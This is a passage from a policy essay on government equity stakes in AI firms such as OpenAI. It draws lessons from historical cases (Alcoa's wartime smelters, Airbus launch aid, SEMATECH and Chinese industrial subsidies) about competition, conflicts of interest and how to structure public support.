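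Existing shareholders would pay for a donation. Warren notes that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI. If every owner gave up 5 percent of its holding, Microsoft would lose about $11.5 billion at the March valuation, so Altman can't make this donation alone. Shareholders might still agree if they expected more public support in return. A $42.6 billion donation would repay only about a quarter of the $175 billion that a tax credit on all of Stargate would have cost.

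### Would a government protect what it owns?

Critics of state ownership object that a government that enforces the rules of a market shouldn't own part of a company competing in it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Cato Institute repeats his example.

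Supporters reply that the public often bears the risk anyway and should be paid for it. Warren accuses OpenAI of keeping its profits private while looking for ways to make the public share its losses. The Intel stake shows how much money a government can miss out on by giving grants with nothing in return.

The reply is convincing when the government has already put money at risk. It doesn't show that the government needs shares, because a fee can also compensate taxpayers for a guarantee. It is less relevant to a donated stake in a company that receives no special help. That company already owes tax on its profits, and a government that wants more revenue can raise the tax for every company.

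But refusing shares wouldn't make the government neutral either. In the guarantee example, the government would lose $5 billion if the company failed, which gives it a strong reason to protect the company from a competitor or an expensive new rule. Trump was also able to put pressure on Nvidia's directors without the government holding shares in the company.

The larger the public stake in an AI company, the more it adds to the temptation to weaken safety rules. If weaker rules raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a fund that owned 5 percent of the company would gain $5 billion, and one that owned 50 percent would gain $50 billion. Voters who expected a payment from the fund might want the weaker rules too.

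Different terms deal with different parts of the problem:

| Worry | Terms that help | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers carry risk without return | A fee that covers the expected loss, or warrants | Officials may underestimate the risk |
| Lenders stop checking the borrower | A guarantee for only part of the debt | Lenders may still expect a rescue |
| Rivals can't borrow as cheaply | The same offer to any company that meets a published standard | Large firms may find the standard easier to meet |
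| Officials run the company | Shares without votes, board seats or vetoes | Informal pressure |
| Officials favour the company they own | A fund that owns shares in many competitors, with managers who don't regulate them | Officials may favour AI over other industries |
| The stake becomes permanent | A fixed date for selling it | Officials may prop up the price before the sale |

One advantage of a fee over shares is that it doesn't grow when the company takes customers from a rival. The government still wants the company to survive, but gains nothing from making it dominant. Warrants bring in more money if the company does very well, so they bring back some of the conflict of interest that shares create.

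A wealth fund also needs rules about its income. PYMNTS points out that Congress would have to vote before anyone could spend money paid into the Treasury, whereas a separate fund could lead to a dispute over who controls it. A separate fund is more dangerous if a president can choose its managers and also decide which AI companies get export licences.

Most of the contracts for these deals are not public, which makes the deals hard to judge. The Cato Institute's *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* argues that none of the laws the administration cites expressly allows it to buy shares in private companies. The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon that power until 2037 for suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It would also require the Pentagon to send the congressional defence committees the full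 terms of its past investments within 30 days.

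## What earlier public-private build-outs did to competition

The US government's stakes in Intel and other companies are too recent for their effects on competition to be known. Older build-outs offer decades of evidence, and one of them began in an industry with a monopoly that the courts had failed to break up.

### Aluminium and the war plants

From 1909 to 1940 the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American producer of primary aluminium (metal made from ore instead of scrap). Even counting imports, it supplied about 90 percent of the market between 1934 and 1938. The Justice Department sued in 1937 and asked the court to dissolve Alcoa (Hanners 2017, *Second break-up*). The trial alone took two years.

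The war changed the aluminium market before the courts did. Military aircraft needed more aluminium than Alcoa could make, so the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender, financed two smelters for Reynolds Metals, a foil maker, and a plant to produce alumina, the refined ore that smelters turn into metal. Reynolds began smelting in May 1941. The RFC then put up $250 million for more plants, which the government would own and Alcoa, Reynolds and a third company would run, according to Time's *More Aluminum*. An RFC subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, owned such factories across the war industries and leased them to operators.

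In his ruling on Alcoa's future, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, federal judge Knox (1950) put the original cost of the government's aluminium plants at $620 million. Their smelters could produce 1.34 billion pounds a year, about twice the capacity of Alcoa's smelters in 1947.

Selling these plants to the highest bidder could have restored the monopoly. If Alcoa had bought every government smelter, it would have held 92 percent of total capacity, with about 1,990 million pounds a year against 162 million for Reynolds. But the Surplus Property Act of 1944 directed officials to dispose of the plants in a way that fostered competition. In March 1945 an appeals court held that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the ingot market, but postponed any remedy until the effects of the sales were clear.

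Officials looked for buyers who could compete with Alcoa at every stage, and they didn't insist on recovering the plants' cost. Time reported that Reynolds leased a $29 million smelter in Arkansas for $535,000 to $1.07 million a year, or 1.8 to 3.7 percent of its cost. Kaiser, an industrial group that had built ships during the war, paid $36 million for an alumina plant, a smelter and a rolling mill. The three plants had cost $90 million to build, by Time's figures, so taxpayers recovered 40 percent.

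Knox's figures give these shares of American primary production:

| Period | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1947 | 55.8% | 28.0% | 16.2% |
| 1948 | 52.3% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| January–September 1949 | 51.2% | 28.4% | 20.4% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for domestic production therefore fell from 10,000 to

51.2² + 28.4² + 20.4² ≈ 3,840

Alcoa increased its own smelting capacity by a third between 1940 and 1947 but lost share because the new producers grew faster. In 1950 Knox declined to break up the company, though he ordered its large shareholders to sell their stock in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company.

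The new producers helped small manufacturers less than one might expect from these shares. Reynolds and Kaiser used most of their metal in their own rolling mills, so Alcoa still made 82 percent of the three producers' sales to independent fabricators in 1949. An AI company that used all of a subsidised data centre to train its own models would likewise do little for startups that need compute.

The government's sell-off turned one producer into three, but Smith, a historian of Alcoa, describes the result as an oligopoly in primary production. Six integrated companies, including all three American ones, made about 65 to 85 percent of aluminium from 1945 to the early 1970s, according to *Mergers and acquisitions* (2024), a chapter of an industry history. They built capacity ahead of demand, which made it hard for newcomers to enter the market without help.

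### Where the war contracts went

The same war also concentrated a great deal of industry. Between June and December 1940 the army and navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts, 60 percent of it to 20 firms and 86.4 percent to 100, according to the official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). Procurement officers favored large contractors because they were personally responsible for delivery and thought a large firm was more likely to finish on time than a collection of small ones.

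*Economic concentration and world war II* (Rose, Houghton and Blair, 1946), a report for a Senate committee on small business, examined the results. Over most of the war, the hundred largest contractors received about two-thirds of prime contracts by value. Firms with fewer than 500 employees accounted for 52 percent of manufacturing in 1939 and about a third in 1944. In a speech presenting the report to the Senate, which *Time* thought contained "a bit of demagogy", James Murray complained that big corporations were also getting the patents on taxpayer-funded wartime research.

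These figures don't show that the contracts made the concentration permanent. A country that suddenly needs battleships and bombers will employ more people in large factories, whoever owns them, and some of that work ends with the war. The report was published in January 1946, too early to measure much of what happened next. Murray's complaint about patents is harder to dismiss, because a patent keeps its value after the contract ends.

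Aluminium production also relied at first on experienced firms, and Alcoa ran most of the government's plants during the war. The difference was that the government still owned the plants in 1945 and had a legal duty to consider competition when it disposed of them.

### Airbus

French and German firms founded the Airbus consortium in 1970, and Spanish and British partners joined later. From the start, Airbus competed with Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, the American companies that dominated the market for large airliners at the time. The partners' governments paid for much of the development of new aircraft through "launch aid", a loan that the manufacturer repays through a levy on each sale.

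Suppose governments lend $3 billion and collect $5 million for each aircraft sold. Ignoring interest, they get their money back after 600 sales. If only 200 sell, they recover $1 billion and lose $2 billion. The manufacturer therefore repays launch aid in full only if the aircraft sells well, and any unpaid part works like a grant, which is why American companies objected to launch aid for decades.

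Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003, and the two have since shared nearly all of the market for large airliners. Two firms with equal shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000. Boeing was by then the only one of three American makers left, as Lockheed had stopped making airliners and Boeing had absorbed McDonnell Douglas. If Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas would have left the market anyway, Airbus prevented an American monopoly, but it may also have hastened their departure.

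Economists have found that much of the public money reached airlines through lower aircraft prices. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimate that prices rose by about 3.7 percent after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe capped direct government support at a third of development costs. The increase suggests that the earlier, more generous support had kept prices down.

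Whether Europe gained overall is less clear. Baldwin and Krugman (1988) simulated competition between the first Airbus, the A300, and Boeing's 767. In their model, buyers gain from the extra competition and Boeing loses profits, but whether Europe gains overall depends on assumptions such as the discount rate, which determines how much a sale in 20 years is worth today. Results have also varied by aircraft. Airbus has sold many thousands of the A320 family, but it ended production of the giant A380 in 2021 after about 250 deliveries. A government that backs a single AI project is likely to get a result closer to the A320's or the A380's than to the average across Airbus aircraft.

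### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH in 1987, a research consortium meant to improve their manufacturing as Japanese competitors gained ground. The Defense Department paid just under half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year. SEMATECH could not sell chips, so the government was supporting research shared by companies that continued to compete.

SEMATECH's terms favoured large firms. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in chip sales would have paid 5 percent of them, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3 percent. Members also had to send engineers to Texas, often for a year or more. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. Protests ended that rule in 1991, although members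 kept an option to buy the equipment six to nine months early.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what the consortium did:

- **Commitment.** Each firm spends too little on research that also helps its competitors. SEMATECH commits members to spending more of it, which would justify a subsidy.
- **Sharing.** Firms repeat each other's experiments. SEMATECH lets them do the work once and spend less, which they have every reason to do without a subsidy.

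Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American chip firms, six of them current or former members, before and after SEMATECH began. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected the whole industry. Membership reduced the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, and the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991, the reduction is

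0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million a year

This supports the sharing explanation. A later reassessment, *SEMATECH Revisited*, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Calling it marginally significant seems too harsh, since one of the main estimates is 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.49, but data on six members are weak evidence about all 14. Irwin and Klenow's method also detects only differences between members and non-members, so it would have found no effect if better equipment had helped every American chipmaker equally.

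The American share of the world chip market recovered, and SEMATECH often gets part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Their productivity results were too imprecise to show whether SEMATECH had contributed.

The effect on competition at home is just as uncertain. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford to join SEMATECH, and three members had left by early 1993, complaining that the money was going to equipment makers instead of research on chipmaking. In 1991 SEMATECH spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. That shift may have been the best thing it did for nonmembers, because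 better equipment helps any chipmaker that can buy it.

### What the statistics add

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) uses records of all medium and large industrial enterprises in China from 1998 to 2007. It focuses on firms with no foreign ownership and at most a minority state share, which leaves about 1.07 million yearly observations.

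They ask whether a firm becomes more productive when aid in its sector reaches many firms or only a few. To measure this, they apply the Herfindahl index to subsidies instead of sales, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the result from 1. If one firm in a city's textile industry gets all the subsidies, the score is 0. If ten firms get equal amounts, it is

1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9

They leave out each firm's own subsidy when calculating its score, because governments may favour firms that are already doing well. They then track the productivity of the same firms over time. Moving from a score of 0 to a score of 1 goes with these gains:

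| Type of aid | Gain in productivity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Subsidies | 3 to 4 |
| Tax holidays | 8.6 to 10.3 |
| Cheap loans | 5.7 to 8.5 |

If the textile industry had ten equal recipients, the figure for subsidies would be about 2.7 to 3.6 points. The effect of subsidies roughly triples when Aghion and colleagues give more weight to aid for younger firms, but it doesn't increase when they give more weight to large firms.

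The paper provides weaker evidence for a second, often-cited finding, that aid works better in sectors where firms already compete. Cities that directed subsidies towards competitive sectors saw no statistically significant gain, and the gain from tax holidays was small. The estimates for tariffs and cheap loans are mostly negative. The paper is good evidence for spreading aid within a sector, but not for choosing the sector by how competitive it is.

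Even the first finding may partly reflect more honest officials or better courts in cities that spread subsidies widely, and excluding a firm's own subsidy doesn't remove that influence. Because the study measures productivity, it also can't show whether the leading firms lost market share.

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews newer studies designed to better separate a policy's effects from the reasons governments adopted it. In one, Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which protected some French regions more than others for reasons unrelated to their industry. Cotton spinners in the better-protected regions adopted machinery faster, and their advantage lasted after the war. Lane found that South Korea's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s raised output in the targeted industries, also with lasting effects.

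The three economists conclude that industrial policy can work more often than many of their colleagues used to think. This answers the objection that governments always waste the money, but not the concern about concentration. South Korea's heavy industry grew together with a few family-controlled conglomerates, so a policy can succeed at building an industry and still leave a few companies in control of it.

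### What separates the cases

| Case | Who received the aid | What happened to the assets | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium plants | Alcoa as an operator, then two challengers | The government owned them, then leased or sold them to challengers | One producer became three |
| Other war contracts | Mostly large firms | Contractors kept much of the know-how and many patents | Small firms lost share during the war |
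| Airbus | One challenger | The consortium kept its designs and repaid loans from sales | Three American makers became one, with one European rival |
| SEMATECH | Mostly large existing firms | Members used the results first | No clear change |

In the two cases where concentration changed most, aid to challengers opened the market, but none of the recipients was a small startup. Reynolds already had a foil business, Kaiser was a large industrial group, and Airbus brought together established manufacturers. Each also received support on the scale its industry required. This limits what a government can learn about frontier AI from the Chinese evidence. Dividing $10 billion among 100 developers would give each $100 million, about a fifth of the estimated cost of Grok-4's training run. Giving five challengers $2 billion each would spread the money less evenly but would probably produce more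 competition at the frontier.

In 1941 the government needed metal quickly and turned to the company that knew how to make it. Because the government owned the plants, it could choose a different company four years later. Grants and tax credits don't leave that choice open, because the recipient owns the plant from the start. Washington's 9.9 percent stake in Intel doesn't let it sell an Intel factory to a competitor either.

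### Smelters last longer than chips

The aluminium plan would be hard to copy with a data centre. A smelter built in 1942 was still worth buying in 1946 and could run for decades, but chips lose value quickly. Suppose a government builds a $10 billion data centre, spending $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on land, buildings and power. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, new chips will do four times as much for the same price after four years. The old chips will then be worth at most $1.5 billion, and perhaps much less because they use more electricity for the same work. The second decision would mostly be about who gets the site and its grid connection.

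For chips, then, access rules have to apply from the first day. A government that wants outsiders to use a fifth of a cluster can't wait until a five-year lease ends to ask for it. For longer-lived parts of the AI supply chain, such as packaging plants, mineral refineries and power lines, the government could still follow the sequence of 1941 to 1946. It could pay an experienced company to build and run a refinery, keep ownership, and later sell the refinery to a competitor. It would also have to ensure the buyer could get cheap electricity, since Knox found that a smelter's useful capacity depended mainly on its power supply.

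Launch aid carries over to AI even less well. Airbus can sell one design for decades and repay the loan gradually, but an AI developer would have to repay its loan in the year or two before its model is out of date. A levy on all the developer's AI revenue would be more realistic than a levy on one model. The "Airbus for AI" proposal has the same difficulty if its backers hope one successful model will pay for the next.

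SEMATECH is easier to copy because manufacturing knowledge stays useful longer than any particular chip. A consortium for advanced packaging could charge every member the same percentage of sales, with no minimum, and let non-members buy the resulting equipment at the same time as members. If the consortium mainly saved large companies from repeating each other's experiments, those companies could pay for it themselves.
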